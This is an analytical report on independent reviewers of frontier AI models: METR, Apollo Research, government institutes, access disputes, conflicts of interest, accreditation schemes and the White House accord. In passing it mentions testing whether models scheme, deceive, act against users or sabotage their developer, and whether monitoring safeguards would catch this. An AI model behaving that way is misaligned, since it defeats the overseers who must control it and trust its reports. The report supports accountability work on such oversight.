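METR's 2025 review and its spring 2026 review of automated research were real challenges to Anthropic. In each, METR identified a specific weakness that Anthropic had missed or played down, and Anthropic corrected its account or was expected to. The US institute's work on ChatGPT Agent also qualifies, since OpenAI fixed the product in response. METR's advice on gpt-oss nearly qualifies, but outsiders can't tell whether the nine changes affected OpenAI's conclusion. The UK institute's test of Mythos 5 exposed a serious fault and prompted an investigation, but the clearest change was to the institute's own methods.

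METR's autumn assessment is harder to judge. METR did more than participate, because it publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important question. But outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, and they can see no sign that the company changed its mind. Apollo's finding was critical and independent, but it also had no visible effect on the developer.

The summary of Mythos 5.2 is closer to participation than to challenge. METR formed its own view, but it had limited access and Anthropic could edit the text. The lightweight review of Anthropic's August report could test the company's argument but not the facts it relied on. The UK institute's December report contains strong independent evidence about what OpenAI's models can do, but it shows little about whether the institute could have changed OpenAI's mind if the two had disagreed.

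Even the best of METR's reviews mainly changed documents. METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were safe after the models had been released, so it could not influence the decision to release them. Who commissions a review may also matter. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) examined the document. A reviewer working for the trust would at least report to someone other than the company's managers.

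## Surveys, interviews and market data on independent reviewers

METR, Apollo Research and two government institutes produced most of the published reviews of the most capable models. Most other reviewers of AI publish little about their work. Evidence about them comes mainly from interviews, counts of firms and the few contracts whose terms are public.

### What reviewers and their clients say

In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". They can look up a firm's staff on LinkedIn, but an impressive profile doesn't show that someone has ever audited an AI system.

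Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that every client needs help defining a good result. One carmaker worried that an AI assistant might distract drivers. No existing test covered this, so her company had to design one. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complained that people use "AI audit" both for a check of a company's procedures and for a test of whether its software is biased. A client who asks two firms for an audit may therefore get different services.

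Fathom, which wants shared standards and accreditation for reviewers, quotes only these three practitioners. It does not state how many people it interviewed, how it chose them or who paid for the work. All three work for firms that sell evaluations, audits or related services, and established firms might gain from accreditation that keeps out newer competitors. Still, the three practitioners' complaints resemble those of the 17 people interviewed about New York's bias audits, who also described unclear rules and trouble getting data.

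Lama Ahmad, who managed outside testing at OpenAI, told a workshop in October 2024 that there was no clear framework for judging which evaluators were trustworthy and in what areas, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Research groups at Stanford, MIT and Princeton organised the workshop with Humane Intelligence. The speakers were invited experts, so their views may not represent the industry as a whole.

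Surveys of developers mostly record whether a review took place. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers it had worked with, and said that testers had received early versions of its o3 model. A list of testers doesn't show what they found or missed.

### What the UK government counted

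The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the country's AI assurance market at more than 524 companies, with about 12,500 staff (an average of 24 per company) and £1.01 billion of economic output in 2024. "Assurance" here means measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are, which companies can also do for their own products. The government says independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market but gives no figure. It also cites an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms without explaining how this relates to the 524.

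The government drew on an economic analysis, roundtables with industry, regulators and assurance providers, and research on auditors' skills done with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It does not report how many people took part. It also wants the industry to grow, and projects a market of £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years.

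The less flattering findings are more convincing because they do not promote the industry. The government calls the quality of the services "currently unclear". Providers told it that they struggle to find people who combine technical knowledge with knowledge of law, governance and a particular sector. They mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. Clients often do not provide information, whether to protect trade secrets or because they never kept proper records.

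The one figure in the roadmap that bears on quality comes from the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. This is a share of tools, not firms, and a good reviewer might avoid the bad tools.

None of these figures measures how well reviewers find faults. A firm that finds 80% of serious faults and one that finds 30% count equally in the number of companies. Interviews have a similar weakness, because a skilled reviewer and one who would have missed the fault anyway may both blame poor results on a lack of access.

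### A few hundred specialists

Far fewer people specialise in the safety of the most capable models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated from public information that the main non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on this. They estimated that METR had about 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its US counterpart had substantially less. The three bodies with staff figures had at least 136 people between them, most of whom worked for the British government.

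Demand has grown quickly since then. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would send staff to work inside the company. Apollo planned to send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If Apollo was still the size it was in January, this would put 30% to 40% of its staff on one client. METR already had six people at Anthropic.

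New laws may require many more reviews. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that Illinois passed an auditing law in July 2026, and that a Massachusetts bill would require yearly audits of the largest developers, plus independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people could answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs AI audit standards, called the task intensive but not insurmountable. Two members of Congress are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while private capacity grows.

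Stein and colleagues compared AI with nine high-risk areas of other industries and estimated that the public bodies overseeing AI audits in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees. They call this a rough first estimate.

When reviewers are scarce, a developer with a legal deadline may have to accept whichever one is available, and a reviewer with too much work may do each job less thoroughly.

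### Few buyers

Reviewers of the most capable models have few potential clients. In December 2026 the White House said that six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Brundage and colleagues note that, in other fields, a client typically threatens an auditor's independence once it pays 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. An auditor that earned the same amount from all six companies would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15%. It could find more clients among banks or hospitals, but its specialists would have less time for the most capable models.

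### Access that the developer controls

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of reviewers and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

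By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo said it might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect this behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research wrote that OpenAI took the assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). The two statements do not show who is right, but the public learned of the dispute within weeks because Apollo had secured the right to explain the limits on its work.

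Apollo Research had wanted deeper access before the project began. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose earlier in development. The argument is sound, since a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release, though Apollo would benefit from deeper access.

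Developers can also make a review harder without refusing anything. Brundage and colleagues list strict limits on how many queries a tester may send, models that change during a test, and access that rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. Companies often won't promise to keep a reviewer's test questions out of training, so the reviewer may have to write new ones for the next model.

### Contracts and the right to publish

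METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes this work as informal pilots or research collaborations and says that METR had not "audited" either model. Anyone who heard only that METR had tested the models could easily have assumed it had audited them.

Some newer agreements are much more open. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms for six weeks of work inside OpenAI, starting in early December 2026. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

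| Subject | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Payment | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends |
| Access | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and selected records; OpenAI decides on any further requests |
| Publication | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
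| Disclosure of limits | Transluce can report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Disputes | Transluce can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the full report |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. If Transluce found a dangerous fault in such a model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not. Because the terms are published, readers at least know that a lack of published results about those models does not mean Transluce found no faults.

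Other developers reveal less. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, according to Brundage and colleagues. For a report on risks at four companies in early 2026, METR let each company approve what private information the report could include.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before a reviewer publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify when a reviewer finds that the developer's evidence is weak, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

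### Terms of use that restrict testing

Researchers who test a product uninvited don't negotiate a contract, but they must accept the developer's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues warn that rules meant to stop misuse can also deter honest testing, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. For example, a researcher might test whether a chatbot service notices someone who splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and sends them from several accounts. This test may break the company's rules, but it works only if the company treats the researcher as an ordinary customer.

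It is unclear how often these fears stop research. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection, which suggests campaigners had few at the time. Such cases are hard to document because a researcher who abandons a project has nothing to publish.

### People who know one another

Reviewers and developers hire from the same small group of experts. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, was married to one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR said he joined the board after the investigation ended.

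Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR's social ties would disqualify an accountant. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of those employees.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former developers are well suited to judge models. METR has also criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, so these ties have not kept it silent. But outsiders can't see any criticisms it softened or dropped.

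Many experts own shares in AI companies, and those in private companies can be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task, while a person with no direct shares in the company led the audit. OpenAI's programme for its four outside groups includes rules on declaring conflicts of interest and on waiting periods.

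### Selling advice, and selling the firm

A reviewer that also advises the clients it reviews, as some of New York's bias auditors did, may end up judging its own work. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing.

Among reviewers of the most capable models, the overlap is more often in research. Apollo worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and later agreed to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. The earlier work probably made Apollo a better-informed reviewer, but it could also make Apollo slower to question methods it knows well. Apollo also sells a product called Watcher, though there is no evidence that this has affected its findings.

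AI companies can also buy the firms that make testing tools. In 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software helps companies test AI applications for security flaws. A customer who uses it to check an OpenAI model would then depend on OpenAI for both the model and the test. The purchase may improve OpenAI's own testing, but it leaves customers with one fewer independent supplier.

### Insurers and large customers

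Insurers could make it cheaper to use a model that has passed a serious review. Brundage and colleagues cite a standard proposed by the AI Underwriting Company, which employs two of them, that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses using audited models. For now, uncertainty about whether ordinary policies cover harm from AI weakens this incentive. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such harm, so that businesses know which risks they still need to cover.

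Large customers can pay for reviews themselves, which gives reviewers a source of income other than developers. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes insecure code or how much its answers vary. But buyers may not choose reviewers well. Fathom reports that when one of the largest US companies wants an evaluation, it calls one of a handful of well-known reviewers. This favors firms with an established reputation, which even a skilled new firm may find hard to earn.

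Governments are large customers too. Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. This would not affect developers that don't sell to governments.

### Public money and charity

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and usage, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It therefore still depends on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues report that charitable donations and payments from developers together fund most organisations that assess AI.

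The UK government has also set up a fund of £11 million, about a sixth of the UK institute's yearly budget, for new ways to test and assure AI. An earlier competition gave just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias. Grants like these can pay for tools that a commercial firm would not develop, but they do not give anyone access to a developer's models.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw access to them. In 2025, METR tested models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen), without either company's involvement. A reviewer can also repeat a colleague's test on the same version years later, which is seldom possible with an online service.

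Reviewers who have only a model's weights do not get internal records or the kind of training data that proved decisive in the hidden-objective experiment. Downloadable models also tend to be less capable than the best closed ones. In April 2026 DeepSeek said its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Reviewers can practise on downloadable models and find faults that closed models may share, but they cannot assume that a closed model will behave the same way.

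### Legal protection for honest research

Researchers have long asked for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. At the 2024 workshop, Geiger said existing law addressed software security testing but needed to cover other AI problems, such as bias and harmful answers. A researcher who shows that a chatbot leaks passwords may therefore have better protection than one who shows that it discriminates.

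Brundage and colleagues want a safe harbour to protect researchers from lawsuits and the loss of their accounts. In return, researchers would have to disclose faults responsibly, follow published rules and avoid misusing sensitive information. Developers can promise this protection in their terms of use without waiting for a new law. A voluntary promise is weaker, however, if the developer can change its terms after an embarrassing finding.

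Paid auditors also worry that a developer could sue them over a critical report that lowered its share price, for damages far larger than the audit fee. Auditors might then refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an independent review would be most useful. Brown told Fathom that auditors need insurance designed for their profession. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors may need some legal protection but warn that too much could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm from a badly audited model.

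## Credentials, standards and rules for choosing reviewers

Developers of the most capable models can ask around about reviewers such as METR or Apollo Research. Hospitals and small banks usually can't check a reviewer's reputation this way, so they may look for a credential. Standards bodies, accountants, lawmakers and reviewers have drawn up rules for who may examine AI systems and on what terms.

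### How accreditation works

Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that a reviewer meets a standard for competence and impartiality. Suppose a vendor of hiring software wants its AI management certified, usually to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The vendor hires a certification body, whose auditors compare the vendor's policies, records and daily practice with the standard. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK or ANAB in the US, checks the certification body. Its assessors read the certification body's procedures and client files, examine how it assesses auditors' competence, and watch some of its auditors at work. The assessors return regularly, and the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

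ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on an older standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars a certifier from advising a company on its management system and then certifying that system. New York City's rules for bias auditors have no equivalent ban. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, including what the audit team must know about the technology.

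Watching auditors work provides better evidence than reading their CVs, because an assessor can see when an auditor accepts a vague answer. But the assessor doesn't know what is wrong with the client either, so if both overlook a serious fault, the audit will look competent.

Accreditation is also optional. A firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it, so a buyer who is shown a certificate should look up who issued it and who, if anyone, accredited the issuer.

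### Certifying a process and testing a model

A certificate for a management system describes how a company works, not how well its models perform. For the credit model that underestimates defaults among self-employed borrowers, a certifier would check that the vendor has a procedure for testing accuracy in different groups, that staff followed it and that a manager approved the results. If the procedure covered age and region but not employment type, the vendor could pass with the fault still in the model. A back-test on self-employed borrowers would expose the fault.

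Process checks have an advantage too, because a test covers only one version of a model, while a good procedure should also catch faults in the next. For the most capable models, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly distinguishes audits of a model, which give the most direct view of dangerous abilities, from audits of governance, which cover more and stay valid for longer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because a model can do harm without being released.

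Buyers easily confuse an audit of a company's controls with a test of its models. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, which help auditors judge whether a company that builds models has put a list of controls in place. An auditor could follow such guidelines carefully and still know little about how the models behave.

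A breast implant scandal shows how badly a process certificate can mislead. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer. In March 2010, French government inspectors discovered that the company was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its products. The company knew about the certifier's visits in advance and had hidden the silicone. A French court convicted its founder of fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland said that the manufacturer had deceived it too, and that its job had been to assess the quality system, not to test implants.

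The reply was partly right about the rules. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or read the company's business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The EU's medical device regulation of the same year made unannounced visits compulsory, with tests of sample products. For an AI vendor, the equivalent would be an unannounced test through an ordinary customer account.

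### Schemes that add tests or better terms

One scheme for AI agents combines a process check with tests of the product. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI, announced it in 2026. An accountant first carries out a SOC 2 examination, an established review of a company's controls in areas such as security. The agent must then earn a certificate under AIUC-1, the underwriting company's standard. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the offering includes technical testing, with new tests every quarter.

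Quarterly tests partly address the problem of silent updates, since a certificate can be at most a few months behind the product. Involving an insurer-like company also improves incentives, because it would lose money if certified agents caused expensive harm. But the scheme is for agents that businesses buy, and a quarterly test of an agent that books travel has little in common with a review of whether a new model might sabotage its developer.

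The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has focused on the terms under which reviewers work. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September signed by more than 100 people, sets out what developers should accept when reviewers work inside their companies. A developer should not own or govern the reviewer, have other significant business with it or make payment depend on its findings. Reviewers should get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, speak to employees in private and report directly to the board. They should control what they write, with redactions allowed only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons. The signatories also want reviewers protected from lawsuits and loss of funding when their conclusions are unflattering.

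AEF-1 is the Forum's attempt to turn such terms into a standard. The letter links to work by METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as examples of early adopters, and calls for much more to be done. Several signatories work for evaluators, which would benefit from secure funding and better access, but others are academics with less to gain, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

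These terms mostly protect honest reviewers from developers and do little to protect the public from poor reviewers. The letter asks for "deep relevant technical expertise" but proposes no way to check for it.

### Europe's code and the American bills

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter normally requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to bring in outside evaluators with expertise in the risk concerned, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security.

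The two main exceptions allow a developer to do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of specialists, but it weakens the duty most in the areas where reviewers are hardest to find. After release, the developer should also give independent evaluators free access to study the model and should not sue them for testing it in good faith.

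METR (2025) has published a free template that developers can adapt for the safety documents the code requires, with headings for qualified evaluation teams and independent assessors. A template like this makes compliance cheaper for a small developer, but filling it in does not prove that the evaluators were competent.

Whitford (2026) reported in August, in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, that US state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors to assess the risks of advanced models. A Massachusetts bill includes frequent evaluations, which would keep the evidence more current than yearly audits alone but would require reviewers to work faster.

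An earlier California bill dealt more directly with bad reviewers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. The attorney general could have revoked a body's designation if the industry came to influence it too much, if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The last ground comes closest to punishing a reviewer for missing a fault, but it would have applied only after the harm had occurred.

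### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as two pages long, with one page for signatures.

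Each company promised four "layers" of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
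2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

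Under the accord, the company should work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord does not define independence or require reviewers to have any qualification, experience or accreditation. None of its four promises obliges a company to publish the auditor's report.

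The wording also limits what the auditor has to judge. An auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" takes the company's intentions as given. If a developer is content for a system to flag half of all dangerous biology questions, and it does, the control is operating as intended, however inadequate it may be.

The fourth promise is the strongest because a reviewer who can speak directly to independent directors has more influence than one who reports to the manager in charge of a launch. US bank supervisors wanted a bank's own validators to have that kind of standing.

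### Deadlines without penalties

The accord contained no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after officials met the six companies. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

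The deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies are to choose their auditors a month before they need to have the standards those auditors will presumably check. An auditor hired early could help to improve the standards, but would then be judging controls it had helped to design. Because specialists are scarce, a company in a hurry might also hire whoever is available.

A company that misses the deadlines or hires a weak auditor faces no penalty under the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also praised the companies' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

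Public promises may still have some effect. The six companies will find it harder to refuse outside review now that their leaders have signed a document supporting it, and a company that has not named an auditor by January will probably have to explain why. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it left open other questions about governing these models.

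### Auditors ask for rules about auditors

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from firms that want to do the reviews. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, calls the lack of a definition of an auditor a "critical gap". Two developers could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality, and their customers would not know. Desai describes a firm that tests safety controls it helped to design, agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for an assessment of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships before work begins, published methods and independent checks on quality.

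Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect the public and also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. New York's more thorough bias auditors face the same problem.

Both firms have a commercial interest in rules based on accreditation, which would favour firms that already have it over research groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and A-LIGN offers SOC 2 and ISO 42001 audits, according to its staff profile *Patrick Sullivan*. Desai concedes that an auditing background doesn't qualify anyone to judge every aspect of an AI system, and that technical evaluators and assurance professionals need each other.

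The main point of their criticism is correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord. That does not establish that accreditation is the remedy.

### The reviewers named so far

Anthropic has named the most outside evaluators. It is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing the most capable models, including how such tests go wrong, and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI has announced its four outside groups. It is not clear whether either company's list will be its response to the accord. The White House announced the December deadlines without naming any auditors.

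Accenture is the most surprising choice. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice the budget of the UK AI Security Institute. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and checking whether the models behave as intended.

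The money could greatly increase the number of people able to do such reviews. It also gives Accenture a large stake in staying on good terms with AI companies. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large customers. Under the Evaluator Forum's conditions, a reviewer should have no other significant business with the developer, so Accenture would appear to fail them. It might still do excellent work, but readers of a clean Accenture report would have good reason to ask for the evidence.

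Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled what information reviewers inside a company should see, how they should report or who should pay for them. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, a commentary for the website Just Security, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all.

### The schemes compared

The table covers the terms for the reviewer. "Not set" means that the scheme leaves the matter open.

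| Scheme | Competence | Independence | Access | Publication | Penalty for a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Knowledge of AI and of auditing; assessors watch some audits | No consulting on the system the body certifies | Policies, records and staff | The certificate, not the full report | Loss of accreditation |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Licensed accountants, plus technical tests of the agent | Accountants' professional rules | The company's controls and the agent | SOC 2 reports usually go to customers in confidence | Accountants can lose their licence |
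| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Deep technical expertise | No ownership by developers, no other significant business, no pay tied to findings | Equal to that of senior staff | Reviewer controls the report, with limited redactions | Not set |
| EU Code of Practice | Expertise in the risk and experience of evaluation | Evaluator must be external and independent | Enough to evaluate the model properly | Developer reports to the EU's AI Office; evaluator controls its own findings | Not set for the evaluator; the EU can fine developers that break the AI Act |
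| California's SB 813, as introduced | Attorney general approves the body's plan | Industry influence is a ground for removal | Left to the body's plan | Yearly report to the state | Loss of designation |
| White House Accord | Not set | "Independent", without a definition | Not set | Not set | None |

The older professions have the strongest penalties, and the Forum gives reviewers the most access. A scheme that combined the two would be much better than any of the six schemes, because a reviewer under ISO/IEC 42006 has a lot to lose but may never get access to a model, while a reviewer on the Forum's terms may see nearly everything and face no penalty for missing a fault.

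None of the six credentials, standards and rules requires reviewers to show that they can find faults, for instance by taking a blind test with planted ones. They rely instead on indirect evidence such as training, experience, a licence or an assessor's impression. Even AIUC-1's quarterly tests assess the AI agent, not the person testing it.

### How much a credential can reveal

A stand-in for skill, such as a credential, is useful only if weak reviewers are less likely to have it than strong ones. Suppose half of all reviewers are strong and half are weak. If 90% of the strong ones and 70% of the weak ones could qualify through courses and paperwork, 56% of those with the credential would be strong, which is hardly better than picking at random. A blind test with twenty planted faults and a pass mark of fourteen would separate the two groups much better. If strong reviewers find 80% of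 faults and weak ones find half, about 91% of the strong reviewers and 6% of the weak ones would pass, so about 94% of those who passed would be strong.

The 90% and 70% figures are invented, because nobody has published a comparison of how well accredited and unaccredited AI reviewers find faults. An accreditation body could run one fairly cheaply by giving both groups the same faulty models. Until someone does, accreditation is reasonable evidence that a firm keeps proper records and manages its conflicts of interest, but weak evidence that it would have caught the fault in the lender's model.

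### An inspector for reviewers

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government. They also want accreditation to have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, and they want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. As a first step that needs no new law, companies, charities, investors and insurers could pay for studies of how good existing audits are and publish the results.

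The main argument for an inspector is that it would give reviewers a financial reason to be thorough. Suppose a thorough review costs a firm $100,000 and a careless one $40,000, and clients pay the same for either. The firm then makes $60,000 more by being careless. If an inspector re-checks one review in five and recognises careless work half the time, the chance of being caught is 10%. Thorough work is therefore more profitable only if being caught costs the firm more than $600,000. A modest fine would not be enough, but the loss of accreditation could be, at least for a firm with many clients. Without an inspector, a careless firm is penalised only if a fault becomes public and someone blames the firm.

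An inspector has to be competent too, and would probably have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. It also has to stay strict, and outsiders can't easily verify that it does, as the dispute over the PCAOB's recent results shows.

A second worry is that accreditation could keep out newcomers, because it costs money and takes time, which favors firms with a compliance department. After the implant scandal, the EU raised its requirements for medical device certifiers, and fewer of them qualified. In 2023 it had to postpone its deadlines, partly because the remaining certifiers could not handle the work. Desai raises the same concern about developers, since smaller ones could not afford a process designed for the largest. Two researchers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, produced the most influential review of face-analysis software without accreditation or an invitation from any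 vendor. A law could avoid part of this problem by requiring accreditation only for the audits it mandates, leaving everyone else free to test and publish.

The third fear is that fixed rules reward box-ticking. In 2023 GovAI, a research group, told a US government consultation that auditors needed strong incentives to find flaws rather than tick boxes, and that there were too few experts and no established methods. Apollo Research argued in an early framework for auditing that compliance audits were inappropriate in many areas because the standards were still immature. Both points still seem fairly sound. METR's most useful question to Anthropic in 2025 was whether training had put pressure on its models' written reasoning. A checklist written a few years earlier would probably not have included that question.

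Brundage and colleagues try to avoid this by standardising the steps of an audit while letting auditors choose their methods and set their own criteria. This freedom is necessary, but it makes the inspector's job harder. An inspector with a checklist can easily see that a reviewer skipped an item, but an inspector without one has to judge whether an unfamiliar method was reasonable, and may favour reviewers who work the way the inspector would.

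Planting faults could avoid this problem, because an inspector can count how many a reviewer finds, whatever method the reviewer uses. A two-person firm with no reputation could take the same test as Accenture. But the inspector would have to keep changing the faults, because reviewers would learn to look for the ones used before.
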